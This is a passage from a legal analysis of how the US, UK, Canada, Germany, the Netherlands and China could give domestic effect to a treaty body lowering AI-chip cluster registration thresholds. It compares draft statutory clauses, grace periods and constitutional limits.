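If the Secretary instead backdated the change, announcing on 10 June that the lower limit had applied since 1 June, a prosecution for those first nine days would punish conduct that was legal at the time. The government probably couldn't save the prosecution by arguing that the statute itself was much older, because in 2013 the Supreme Court applied the ex post facto ban to sentencing guidelines that a commission had toughened under an older statute.

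The firm's better argument is that it did nothing on 1 June except continue to own its computers. *Lambert v. California* (1957) concerned a woman convicted under a Los Angeles ordinance that required people with felony records to register if they stayed more than five days. She had lived there for over seven years and did not know about the ordinance. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because she had merely failed to act and nothing about living in a city would have prompted her to ask about a register.

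Courts have rarely extended *Lambert*. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld charges over unregistered hand grenades without requiring proof that the owners knew the grenades were unregistered, because anyone with a grenade should expect regulation. AI chips fall somewhere between *Lambert* and the grenade case. A small animation studio might never have heard of the treaty, but a firm that had stopped at exactly sixteen chips would find it much harder to claim it did not know a limit existed.

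### A new number and a new way of counting

A change in how the treaty body measures capacity would give owners less warning than a new limit. For example, NVIDIA advertises two speeds for the H100's 16-bit operations. The ordinary rate is about 990 trillion per second. The other, about 1,979 trillion, assumes that the chip can skip certain calculations involving zeros. Suppose the treaty body began counting the higher rate but still defined one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations. A single eight-chip server would then count as

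8 × 1,979 ÷ 990 ≈ 16 H100-equivalents.

The one-server firm would now exceed a limit of 8, even though neither the limit nor the firm's computer had changed. A vagueness challenge would fail because the new formula is exact. But an owner who checks only the limit could miss the change in the formula. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing a table of common chip models with their current scores.

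What an owner must know to be convicted depends partly on how the offence is worded. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically, the feature that made it an illegal machine gun. It did not have to prove that he knew the law. By analogy, prosecutors might need to show only that the one-server firm knew it owned eight H100s and their advertised speed. If Congress wants to protect owners who overlook a new formula, it has to require proof that they knew their cluster was covered.

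Vagueness is a more serious objection when the definition depends on a description. The draft's phrase "designed primarily" for AI computation could leave the owner of a room full of gaming cards unsure whether the definition covers them. Official guidance would help, but only if it were published before the prosecution.

### Time to comply

The Constitution does not set a standard grace period, so Congress would have to choose one. Toymakers, for example, get 180 days. In December 2018 the federal firearms agency decided that bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, were machine guns, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the agency had misread the statute. The grace period could not correct that mistake, but it had given owners a lawful way to dispose of their bump stocks while the rule was in force.

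Congress could forbid owners to sell, move or split up a newly covered cluster from the first day, but give them 60 days to register it. This would answer the usual objection to a grace period, which is that dishonest owners would use it to hide their chips. It would also give even a thirty-day emergency limit some effect, since the chips would have to stay in place while the Council decided whether to keep the lower limit.

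Some owners would break the freeze without knowing about it, so the first penalties should be civil. An agency could fine a firm that registered late and reserve prosecution for one that knowingly stayed unregistered after receiving a written warning. The warning would also count as actual notice if publication were disputed. The Lacey Act similarly reserves felony charges for people who knew the wildlife was illegal and sets lesser penalties for those who would have known if they had taken due care.

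An agency cannot send written warnings to owners it doesn't know about, and under a limit of 16, nobody with a smaller cluster had to register. Chip sellers could forward notices to their past customers, but this would miss second-hand buyers. Congress would also need to make it a crime for owners to conceal a cluster they know is covered, whether or not they have received a warning.

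## The same question under other constitutions

If the two-server firm were in London, it could not rely on the nondelegation doctrine, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for giving away too much power. In Berlin the firm would have a strong objection if the government tried to punish it, and in Amsterdam parts of the treaty might apply without any statute. These differences matter most in countries that, unlike the United States and China, have no veto under MIRI's November draft.

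### United Kingdom

The Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* explains that treaties do not automatically become part of British law, so Parliament may need to pass a statute. Parliament has little control over the treaty itself. The government must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by objecting repeatedly, but it has never objected. The House of Lords has objected once, in January 2024, to a treaty with Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later.

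Parliament can, however, let British law change along with a treaty, and it has done this for shipping. Ministers used to write new regulations whenever the IMO, the UN shipping agency, changed a convention, and they fell far behind. The shipping minister, Robert Courts, estimated in the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) that each set of regulations took about two years, mostly for policy work and analysis before drafting. Thirteen sets that international rules required were overdue. By December 2022 the government had made seven of them, according to a ministerial letter in the same committee's *Correspondence* (2022).

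The delays put British ships at a disadvantage. Lord Greenway told the House of Lords that foreign ports could challenge British ships for failing to meet the latest standards, while British inspectors could not hold foreign ships to those standards (*Deregulation Bill Debate*, 2014, republished by the website Parallel Parliament). He was supporting a clause that added section 306A to the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* (1995) in 2015.

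Section 306A lets ministers write shipping regulations that refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". The official notes, *Section 106*, explain that later changes can then take effect without further legislation or any other regulatory document. Two details would be useful in a chip statute:

- A modification includes "supplementary provision made under the instrument" as well as a change to its text. That wording could cover many decisions by a treaty body, which the Clean Air Act did not mention in *NRDC v. EPA*.
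- The regulations may specify when a modification takes effect for British purposes. For a chip treaty, they could supply the date that MIRI's draft leaves out.

For example, in 2023 British ministers made overdue regulations on ship construction that included an ambulatory reference to one chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The IMO then adopted new standards for lifting equipment and anchor-handling winches. These took effect in Britain through that reference on 1 January 2026, without ministers having to spend another two years on regulations. The government reported the change in a *Written statement to Parliament*.

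British regulations can also refer to official notices that the government itself updates. Courts gave the committee the example of a regulation requiring a ship to carry the number of lifeboats stated in a notice. If that number changes from two to four, an owner whose ship still carries two commits an offence under the regulation, even though the notice is not legislation. The committee's chair replied that members worried about guidance turning into regulation and back again.

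Other members of the Lords object more strongly to such powers. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), a peer presented a committee's view that letting outside bodies make binding rules may damage democratic accountability more than letting a minister make them. The committee was concerned with professional bodies, whose rules can be legally enforceable even if Parliament never sees them. It wanted any such power to be limited and specific, and the rules to be at least laid before both Houses.

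If the technical body lowered the chip limit from 16 to 8, Parliament might have no formal opportunity to consider the change as either a treaty or a regulation. Decisions by joint treaty bodies fall outside the 21-day scrutiny procedure for treaties, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster* (2026) warned that treaty amendments might fall outside it too.

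Section 306A applies only to shipping, so a British chip statute would need its own version. If it had one, the two-server firm would have to register on the date fixed by the regulations. The firm could ask a court whether the minister had the power to make those regulations, or whether the technical body had made the change "under" the treaty, but it could not argue that Parliament lacked the power to allow the arrangement.

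### Canada

Section 18.1 of Justice Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985) provides that a power to make regulations includes the power to incorporate a document "as it is amended from time to time". This gives Canadian departments a general version of the power that British ministers have for shipping. By contrast, the Federal Register's regulations limit American agencies to incorporating a single edition of a document.

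Parliament added section 18.1 in 2015 to end a long dispute. The Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations had argued that a department could not use moving references without express permission, because whoever amended the outside document would in effect be writing the regulation. The Department of Justice disagreed. The committee's *Accessibility of Documents Incorporated by Reference in Federal Regulations* recounts the dispute and accepts that the new law resolved it. The law does limit a department's use of documents it writes itself, since officials could otherwise avoid the procedure for amending regulations by editing those documents. That limit would not stop a department from adopting a treaty body's definition.

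The government argued that moving references give regulators access to the expertise of leading standards bodies, according to openparliament.ca. Elizabeth May, a Green member of Parliament, called the general use of such references ["anti-democratic"]. Another member objected that departments need not register an incorporated document or publish it in the *Canada Gazette*, the official journal.

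The joint committee also complains that section 18.3 requires departments to make incorporated documents "accessible" without defining the word. Environment officials thought a test standard for chromium plating met that requirement even though it cost US$48 and existed only in English. The rules on transporting dangerous goods incorporated 36 outside standards that would cost about $7,000 to buy. The committee recommended free access to current and former versions, in both English and French.

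Former versions would matter a great deal under a chip treaty. Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit to 8 for June, it returns to 16 in July, and prosecutors charge a Toronto firm in September over chips it held in June. The firm could keep those chips under the current text, so its lawyers would need the June text. The committee also suggested that a moving reference might expire unless the department renewed it, which would force officials to review it occasionally.

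Under section 18.6, a person cannot be convicted or penalised over an incorporated document that was not accessible at the time. A Canadian owner would therefore have a clearer defence than an American owner has under *Lambert*. But the section covers only documents incorporated in regulations. Canada's chemical weapons statute now has its moving reference in the act itself, so a chip statute modelled on it should include a similar defence.

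### Germany

Germany's Basic Law requires a federal statute approving any treaty on a subject of federal legislation. The government can then let the treaty develop to some extent without another vote. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the government's acceptance of a new strategic concept for NATO, finding that the concept stayed within the programme the legislature had approved. By the same reasoning, a limit lowered to 8 could probably bind Germany internationally if the approved treaty already contained the procedure for lowering it.

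German lawyers call a moving reference a *dynamische Verweisung*. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) has held that the Basic Law does not rule these references out, but that some need especially strict review. When one lawmaker refers to rules that another lawmaker can change, the reference moves legislative power in a way that is easy to overlook. Applying the limit to a German firm by referring to future decisions of a technical body led by American and Chinese appointees would raise that concern.

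A delegated definition is safer, but under Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law, a statute that lets a minister make regulations must itself determine the content, purpose and scope of that power. This requirement resembles the American intelligible principle. The Federal Constitutional Court recently applied Article 80 to strike down a criminal provision.

That case concerned beef labels. A Berlin court had fined a defendant €25,000, calculated as 250 daily units of €100, according to the German Federal Bar's *Stellungnahme zum Vorlagebeschluss des LG Berlin vom 16. April 2015*. To find the offence, a reader had to follow three texts:

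1. The Beef Labelling Act made it a crime to break certain EU rules, but only those that a ministry identified by regulation.
2. The ministry's regulation identified a provision of an EU regulation from 2000.
3. The EU provision contained the actual labelling duties.

In *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) struck down the criminal provision of the Beef Labelling Act because the legislature had let the ministry decide what conduct was punishable. People must be able to tell from the statute what conduct can lead to criminal punishment. In *Weitreichende Sanktionslücken im Wirtschaftsstrafrecht durch die Entscheidung des BVerfG*, Bülte (2016) asked whether the ruling would leave wide gaps in business criminal law.

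The government responded less drastically than that title suggests. A bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2018), the elected chamber, moved the offences into the statute, made them administrative instead of criminal, and raised the maximum fine. According to the bill, courts had imposed practically no criminal penalties under the old provision apart from the one in this case.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) accepted a similar chain of references in *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020). The food statute in that case let the ministry link an EU rule to an offence only if the rule corresponded to a prohibition the legislature had already described, so the ministry could not create a new kind of offence.

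A German chip statute should follow the food law. It could make keeping an unregistered covered chip cluster an offence, explain what registration involves, and let a ministry lower the limit within stated bounds. The two-server firm would have to register when the ministry's regulation took effect. A statute that punished "any breach of the technical body's rules that the ministry specifies" would probably be unconstitutional, even if it let Germany follow the treaty quickly. The German transport ministry already uses regulations to adopt regular changes to the European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road.

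Article 24 of the Basic Law also lets the legislature transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute. Germany could use it if a treaty gave the technical body direct authority over chip owners. MIRI's draft treaty puts its duties on states, so Germany would still need its own rules for companies.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch constitution is the most open of the five to decisions made abroad. Its main rules on treaties are as follows:

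- Article 91 requires parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country, except in cases set out by statute.
- Article 92 lets a treaty give legislative, administrative and judicial powers to an international organisation.
- Article 93 makes treaty provisions and decisions of international organisations binding on everyone after publication, if their content is capable of binding everyone.
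- Article 94 prevents courts from applying a Dutch statute that conflicts with such a provision or decision.
- Article 95 leaves the rules for publication to statute.

Under Article 7(f) of the statute on approving treaties, parliament need not approve a change to an annex whose content merely carries out the treaty's main provisions (Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service, 1994). The government applied this exception to a road traffic convention, according to a document on 1848, a database of parliamentary papers. It submitted changes to two articles for approval but not the accompanying changes to two annexes.

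The exception can also cover changes to what a treaty regulates. Officiële bekendmakingen's *Overzicht van verdragen zonder vereiste van parlementaire goedkeuring* includes 2015 changes to the Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous chemicals and to an annex of the convention against doping in sport. Adding a chemical to a list is more like adding gaming cards to a chip treaty than like lowering a number, so the Dutch parliament might not vote on adding gaming cards either.

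A state commission complained in 2010 that the statute allowed too large an exception to parliamentary approval. The cabinet replied that approval was unnecessary in only a few exceptional cases, according to Officiële bekendmakingen. Since July 2017 the government has had to tell parliament which provisions of a treaty it thinks could bind everyone. But that duty applies when the government submits a treaty for approval, so it seems not to cover annex changes made without approval.

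MIRI's draft puts the number 16 in Article II, not in an annex, so Article 7(f) would not clearly cover a reduction to 8. The government could argue that the reduction was a decision by an international organisation under a power parliament had already approved, rather than a treaty amendment. If negotiators want countries like the Netherlands to adopt new limits quickly, they should put the number in a technical annex.

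The limit also might not bind the firm directly, because the draft tells states to ensure that clusters are declared. But wording addressed to states does not always prevent direct effect in the Netherlands. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court applied a provision of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty that required governments to protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The court found the provision precise enough to override a Dutch exemption for small cafés. An Amsterdam court could similarly refuse to apply a Dutch exemption for clusters below 16.

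Removing an exemption is easier than punishing an owner. Dutch criminal law requires conduct to be an offence in law before it takes place, and MIRI's draft does not create offences or set penalties for companies. The Netherlands would need a statute to do that, even if the definition came directly from the treaty.

The publication rule also protects the firm, because under Article 93 an unpublished limit could not bind it, even if the Director-General had declared an emergency. A proposal in the Staatscourant (2025), the official gazette, would let the government publish some annexes through an electronic link in its treaty series or, if that was impossible, make them available for inspection. A link would be fast enough for a thirty-day limit, but owners would need to know when the linked document changed.

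### China

China gives ministries wide power to update lists that implement treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many others. The treaty procedure law of 1990 generally requires an amendment to go through the same kind of procedure as the original treaty. It does not clearly settle whether a decision that the technical body makes under an existing power counts as an amendment.

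China can change its domestic lists of controlled chemicals without a legislative vote. Under the State Council's 1995 regulation, the ministry responsible for the industry proposes the lists and publishes them once the State Council approves. The industry ministry published new lists in June 2020, the same month the Novichok listing took effect internationally.

China's rules on ozone-depleting substances show how a ministry's list can go beyond the regulation it is issued under. In October 2021, shortly after the Kigali Amendment took effect for China, the environment ministry and other departments added HFCs to the list. But the State Council's regulation at the time defined the listed substances as chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which HFCs do not. The State Council amended the regulation in December 2023. A ministry that regulates chips could create the same mismatch by adding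 general-purpose processors to a list that a regulation limited to "AI chips".

China's Export Control Law of 2020 also lets the responsible departments adjust the list of controlled goods. With the State Council's approval, they can control unlisted goods for up to two years. That power concerns exports, so a rule requiring a firm in Shenzhen to register chips it already owned would need another legal basis. The State Council could probably provide one by regulation and let a ministry set the limit. The firm would then have to register when the ministry's announcement took effect. It would have little chance of challenging the limit directly, because Chinese courts do not hear lawsuits against regulations or other generally binding administrative orders.

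### Countries with a veto and countries without one

The table assumes that each country has passed a chip statute suited to its constitution and that the technical body has lowered the limit from 16 to 8 under MIRI's November draft.

| Country | Can it veto the lower limit? | What would bind the two-server firm? | Would the legislature vote again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | An order or regulation by the Secretary | No |
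| China | Yes | A ministry's announcement | No |
| United Kingdom | No | An existing ambulatory reference | No |
| Canada | No | An existing ambulatory reference | No |
| Germany | No | A ministry's regulation | No, if the statute already describes the offence |
| Netherlands | No | The published decision, with Dutch law supplying penalties | Possibly, because the number is not in an annex |

Unlike the United States, Britain and Canada could not veto the limit, but they could adopt it automatically. American courts raise more doubts about automatic adoption. The democratic objection is strongest in the countries without a veto. In *Alaska v. Kerry*, Judge Gleason answered it by pointing to the Secretary of State's power to refuse an amendment, which a British minister would not have under the November draft. MIRI's earlier version would give Britain a permanent seat on the fifteen-member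 Council, but other members could still outvote it.

A legislature without an international veto could repeal its moving reference, but the country would then be in breach unless it withdrew from the treaty and gave up its covered clusters. The Hansard Society's *Dynamic alignment with EU rules* (2026) describes a similar problem in British plans to follow EU law in certain areas, where political and economic pressure may stop Parliament from using any formal power it has to refuse. Public Law for Everyone's *"Dynamic alignment" with EU rules* (2026) nevertheless argues that following EU rules in this way is neither unconstitutional nor undemocratic.

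Northern Ireland has a compromise between automatic adoption and a vote on every change. Under the Windsor Framework, an agreement between Britain and the EU, amendments to listed EU laws apply there automatically unless they are blocked through a procedure called the Stormont Brake. Adding a new EU law requires Britain's agreement, and the British government must normally first obtain the Northern Ireland Assembly's approval, with support from both unionists and nationalists. It can proceed without that approval in exceptional circumstances, or if the new law would not create a regulatory border with the rest of the United Kingdom.

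A country without a veto could divide changes to a chip treaty in the same way. A reduction in cluster size, such as from 16 to 8, would take effect automatically, so an emergency reduction would not be delayed. A new category, such as gaming cards, would wait for a vote in the national legislature. The treaty would have to permit this wait, since otherwise a country whose legislature voted no would be in breach. Under the Windsor Framework, the two sides must respond to a refusal by first looking for another solution. If they find none, the EU may take "appropriate remedial measures". Chip negotiators could adopt a similar rule and specify the measures in advance, such as a limit on exports of the disputed chips to the country that refused.

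## Four draft clauses tested on one lowered threshold

Congress could word a chip statute in four main ways, and the same treaty change would apply to the two-server firm on a different date under each. Suppose MIRI's November draft is in force and the firm still keeps its sixteen H100s in one room. On 1 June the Director-General uses the urgent power to lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. The change would otherwise lapse at the end of 30 June, but the Executive Council approves it that day, with the American member voting in favour, so the lower limit stays in force.

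The draft gives owners no time to comply, so on a strict reading, the United States breaches the treaty from 1 June until US law bars the firm from keeping undeclared chips.

### Clause A: the number is in the statute

> "Covered chip cluster" means a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total.

Neither the urgent change nor the lasting one affects the firm, because no court would read the statute's "16" as 8. The firm's duty begins only when Congress amends the statute, and since Congress makes that decision itself, the firm has no nondelegation argument.

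The United States partly controls how long the breach lasts. If the American member withheld approval on 30 June, the treaty limit would return to 16 and the breach would end after thirty days. A delegate who knows that Congress will not act has a good reason to withhold approval, so a fixed number gives Congress some influence over the Council's decisions. Canada could not end a breach this way under the November draft, and it once took four years to update a copied list of chemicals.

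### Clause B: an agency must copy the change

> When the limit under the Agreement changes, the Secretary shall within 14 days issue an order setting the same limit for this Act, for as long as the change remains in force. The usual rulemaking procedures do not apply to the order.

The closest precedent is 21 U.S.C. § 811(d), part of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts restricted drugs into five schedules. Ordinarily, the Attorney General must get a scientific evaluation from the health department, weigh eight factors and hold a formal rulemaking to add a drug. Subsection (d)(1) removes those steps when a treaty requires the United States to control the drug. The Attorney General then "shall issue an order" placing it in whichever schedule is "most appropriate to carry out such obligations". In practice, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issues the order, and a regulation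 available on FindLaw requires it to publish the order in the Federal Register.

Most of these orders start with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. The World Health Organization recommends a listing, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs accepts or rejects it by simple majority (Pennington and Zorn, *The Controlled Substances Act*, 2023). The decision binds each country on the day it receives notice. A country can't veto the decision, but it can ask another UN body, the Economic and Social Council, to review it.

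The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) gives the dates for two synthetic opioids of a type called nitazenes:

- On 12 March 2025 the Commission voted to list them.
- On 9 June the UN notified the United States, whose duty to control them then began.
- On 15 August the DEA banned them temporarily under its domestic emergency power.
- On 12 January 2026 it published a permanent order under the treaty provision, effective 11 February.

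The drugs were thus missing from the American schedules for 67 days after the duty began, until the DEA temporarily banned them under its emergency power. An order under the treaty provision took 247 days to come into effect, longer than the seven-month Novichok gap. The DEA had little reason to hurry once the temporary ban was in place, but section 811(d)(1) also sets no deadline.

Clause B sets a 14-day deadline, so the firm's duty would begin by 15 June and the breach would last two weeks at most. That deadline is ambitious by the DEA's standards. It announced on 26 June 2025 that it intended to ban seven other nitazenes temporarily, and published the order 111 days later, on 15 October. But the DEA must make findings about danger to the public before a temporary ban, whereas the Secretary would only have to copy a number.

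It is less clear whether a court would accept clause B. Pennington and Zorn argue that section 811(d)(1) is unconstitutional because it lets UN bodies create American crimes and gives the DEA no power to refuse. The federal appeals court in Washington interpreted the provision in 1977 and did not strike it down. Pennington and Zorn understate how much American officials decide. The Office of Legal Counsel (2024), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Single Convention does not require the government to keep marijuana in either of the two strictest schedules. The government could use Schedule III and add regulations to cover what the treaty still required, though the office called this a close question.

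The Acting Attorney General relied on that opinion in April 2026, when he moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III. He wrote that he was choosing among "several legally viable scheduling options," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

The marijuana order shows that section 811(d)(1) leaves an official a real choice and that an administration can put such a power to a new use. The order loosened American law and did not respond to a new UN listing. It took effect at once, while a broader proposal from 2024 still had to go through a hearing. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the order during a legal challenge, according to Angell (2026), in *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*. The challenge was still pending in late November, when opponents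 filed a brief calling the order "audacious agency overreach", according to Angell (2026), in *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*.

Clause B would be harder to use in this way, because the Secretary may act only when the treaty limit changes and may only copy it. But the duty to copy also makes the clause harder to defend. In *Consumers' Research*, the private company's figures needed an agency's consent, and a Secretary who has to copy every change cannot withhold consent. A court would probably still uphold the lasting limit, because the American member of the Council voted for it, but the urgent limit is more doubtful. Congress could make the clause easier to defend by letting the Secretary refuse a change that the treaty body had no power to make.

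Congress could also copy the cut-off date in section 811(d)(1), which covers only treaties "in effect on October 27, 1970", the day the Act became law. New listings under those treaties still count. A chip statute could similarly follow only changes made under the Agreement's procedure as it stood at enactment. If the parties later allowed the Council to outvote the United States, limits adopted that way would have no domestic effect without a new statute. The wording would have to be explicit, because a date alone may not exclude later treaty amendments. The DEA's 2026 order, for example, refers to the Single Convention "as amended by the 1972 Protocol", which came after the cut-off.

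### Clause C: the change takes effect unless an official rejects it

> A change to the limit under the Agreement takes effect for this Act 30 days after the Secretary publishes it, unless the Secretary rejects it by published order within that time.

Under this clause, the urgent change never binds the firm by itself. If the Secretary publishes it on 1 June, the thirty days end on 1 July, and by then the change has either lapsed or become lasting.

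The clause does not specify whether the Council's approval on 30 June is a new change that needs its own notice. If it is, the firm's duty begins on 30 July, 59 days after the treaty limit fell; otherwise it begins on 1 July. In a prosecution, a court would probably choose the later date, since judges tend to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The breach would then last until 30 July.

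The Secretary decides, at least formally, whether to accept the change. A court would probably uphold the clause because, as in *Alaska v. Kerry*, an American official can refuse the change. The clause's weakness is that the Secretary can accept a change by doing nothing. Congress could fix this by requiring the published notice to include a signed statement that the Secretary has reviewed the change and does not object.

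Rejecting the change would keep the firm outside the definition but leave the breach in place, because the draft does not let a party opt out of a limit the Council has approved. The Secretary would therefore need to settle any objection with the American delegate before the Council votes.

### Clause D: the treaty as changed from time to time

> "Covered chip cluster" has the meaning given in Article II of the Agreement, as changed from time to time, including by an urgent change.

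The firm's duty begins on 1 June, and the definition itself does not put the firm in breach. The Director-General decides for June, and the Council for the period after.

A court would probably treat the two periods differently. From July, the government could point to the American vote and to Congress's explicit wording. It would have a reasonable chance of winning, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on such a clause. The firm would have a strong defence against punishment for June, because no American official had approved the change by then. The firm might not even have heard of the change, since clause D does not require anyone in the United States to publish it.

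| | When does the firm's duty begin? | Who decides? | What would a court probably do? | How long is the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed number | When Congress amends the statute | Congress | Uphold it | From 1 June until Congress acts |
| B: agency must copy | By 15 June | The treaty body, through the Secretary's order | Uphold the lasting limit; the urgent one is doubtful | Up to 14 days |
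| C: takes effect unless rejected | 1 July or 30 July | The Secretary | Uphold it, especially with a signed review | 30 or 59 days |
| D: treaty as changed | 1 June | The treaty body | Reject punishment for June; the lasting limit is uncertain | None |

Clause D is best for compliance but most likely to fail in court. Congress could make clauses B, C and D easier to defend by adding limits.

### Floors, ceilings and one-way powers

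Congress could provide that the limit may never fall below 4 H100-equivalents or rise above 16. The floor of 4 protects owners of very small clusters and shows a court that Congress set boundaries. But if the treaty body lowered its limit to 3, American law would stay at 4 and the United States would be in breach. The ceiling of 16 would not cause a breach, because if the treaty body raised its limit to 32, the United States would cover more clusters than it had promised to.

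Some legislators might prefer a power that can only lower the limit, so that a later administration cannot quietly loosen it. But suppose the Council had refused to approve the urgent limit of 8 on 30 June. The treaty limit would have returned to 16, but the two-server firm would still have had to register at home because nobody had the power to raise the domestic limit. A tighten-only clause therefore needs an exception that restores the old limit when an urgent change lapses.

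A power only to loosen the limit is much easier to defend in court, because an official could relieve owners of a duty but never impose one. It would be of little use for this treaty, however, because the United States would fall into breach whenever the treaty threshold fell. A compromise is to let the domestic limit move both ways but never become stricter than the treaty's, much as Congress told the EPA to be "not more stringent" than the Montreal Protocol.

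### Delayed effect

Delaying the domestic change gives owners time to comply, but it puts the state in breach until the change takes effect, unless the treaty allows the delay. Negotiators could solve this by putting a grace period in the treaty.

Scher and colleagues consider a staged timetable for the first inventory of chips. Data centres with more than 100,000 chips would have ten days, and those with more than 10,000 would have another thirty. They acknowledge that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Staging by size would not help much if the threshold fell from 16 to 8, because every newly covered owner has a small cluster. Staging the duties would make more sense, with a ban on moving chips first and registration later.

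### Why one house cannot cancel a new limit

The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out a clause letting either the House or the Senate cancel the Secretary's order by resolution. Members of Congress might want such a clause so they could quickly stop a new limit they dislike.

Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration statute let the Attorney General suspend a deportation but let either house of Congress reverse that decision, and the House did so in Chadha's case. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this one-house veto was a legislative act, so it needed the approval of both houses and had to go to the President. A resolution cancelling the limit of 8 would also be a legislative act, because it would change the two-server firm's legal duties. Even a resolution passed by both houses would fail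 if Congress did not present it to the President.

Justice White, dissenting, thought the majority was too formal about the separation of powers in a modern government. His concern applies to chips because, if Congress cannot reserve a veto, it must either set every number itself or give an agency power that is hard to take back.

The U.S. Supreme Court noted that only four provisions of the Constitution let one house of Congress act alone with the force of law, and one of them is the Senate's power over treaties. The Senate could therefore approve the chip treaty on the condition that the President not agree to a lasting limit below 4 without its consent. That condition would control which international commitments the United States accepts, but it would not let the Senate cancel a domestic order afterwards.

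Congress can still use a joint resolution of disapproval, which passes both houses and goes to the President like a bill. A President whose own Secretary issued the order will probably veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override. Such resolutions succeed mostly when a new President wants to undo a predecessor's rules. But a statute can guarantee a prompt vote with limited debate, so a majority can force members to take a public position. It can also delay new limits for a set number of days while Congress considers them.

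The Congressional Review Act already gives Congress a fast procedure for disapproving agency rules, and the DEA reported its nitazene order to both houses under that Act. The procedure would fit a chip treaty badly. Once Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form without a new statute, so a vote against a limit of 8 this year might prevent the Secretary from adopting 8 or even 7 later. Also, under clause D there is no agency rule to disapprove. A chip statute should therefore create its own resolution that names the treaty change and cancels only that change.

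### Expiry and fallback

The statute could instead make each lower limit expire unless Congress approves it by joint resolution. If the Secretary's order of 15 June lasted 180 days, the limit for the firm would return to 16 on 12 December unless both houses and the President had agreed to keep it at 8. Either house could end the lower limit by declining to vote. This is close in effect to the veto in *Chadha*, but it is lawful because the limit would end under a rule that Congress had already enacted. The return to 16 would also put the country back in breach if the treaty limit was still 8.

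Federal drug law shows how expiry can work over several years. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban several times before making it permanent in July 2025. Lawmakers had to keep returning to the subject, but dealers and researchers did not know until 2025 whether the ban would last.

A fallback clause protects against a different risk, a court ruling that the moving definition is invalid:

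> If a court holds that a limit set under this section is unenforceable, the limit is 16 H100-equivalents.

Without this sentence, a ruling in favour of the two-server firm might leave the statute with no enforceable definition, and the owner of 100,000 H100s could then claim to be free of the treaty as well. The sentence keeps the large owner covered, so that owner has little to gain from suing. Congress similarly included an alternative procedure in a 1985 budget law in case a court struck down the main one. The Supreme Court struck down the main procedure the next year in *Bowsher v. Synar*, and the alternative took effect.

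The fallback could also protect a compromise behind the statute. In *Chadha*, the Court struck down the veto but left the Attorney General's power in place, without the check Congress had attached to it. If members agree to let the Secretary lower the limit only because Congress must approve the change within 180 days, they should provide that the limit returns to 16 if a court strikes down the approval requirement.

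The drafters should also decide which court's ruling triggers the fallback. If a single trial judge's decision were enough, the national limit could change back and forth as the case went through appeals.

### Consulting before the vote abroad

Congress has more influence over a limit before the United States accepts it than afterward. The later paragraphs of section 811(d), on the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, are a good model. When the UN commission proposes to list a drug under that convention, the State Department must inform the health department, which publishes a summary and invites comments. The health department then makes a recommendation that binds the American representative in the negotiations.

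A chip statute could require the same of the Secretary of Commerce. Owners could then object before the limit fell, and a court could see that an American official had considered the cost to them. The President might object that Congress was interfering with diplomacy, but that objection is weaker when one executive department instructs another than when Congress dictates the vote.

The consultation would come too late to stop an urgent change, which takes effect without a vote. The Secretary could still collect comments in early June and send the delegate a recommendation before the Council decided on the 30th.

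The same part of the drug statute also allows prompt compliance while keeping the full domestic procedure. If the ordinary proceedings will not finish by the treaty's deadline, the Attorney General issues a temporary order that meets the country's minimum obligations and lasts until those proceedings produce a permanent result. Under a similar clause for chips, the Secretary could order the two-server firm to register and leave its chips in place, then hold a normal rulemaking on whether it must move them to a larger data centre.

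### A change of metric

All of these numerical limits depend on the unit staying the same. Suppose the treaty body keeps the limit at 8 but halves the unit, so one H100-equivalent means 495 trillion operations per second instead of 990. Each H100 now counts as two. The one-server firm's total rises from 8 to 16, so the firm now owns a covered chip cluster. The statutory floor of 4 does not prevent this, because the limit is still 8. If the limit later fell to 4, the definition would cover anyone with more than two H100s.

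Even clause A could change in this way. If the statute fixed the number at 16 but took its definition of "H100-equivalent" from the treaty as amended, a treaty amendment could make 16 H100s count as 32. The two-server firm would then have to register, even though Congress had not voted on the change.

The first remedy is to write the floor in a unit that the treaty body cannot change. Four H100s come to

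4 × 15,840 = 63,360 TPP,

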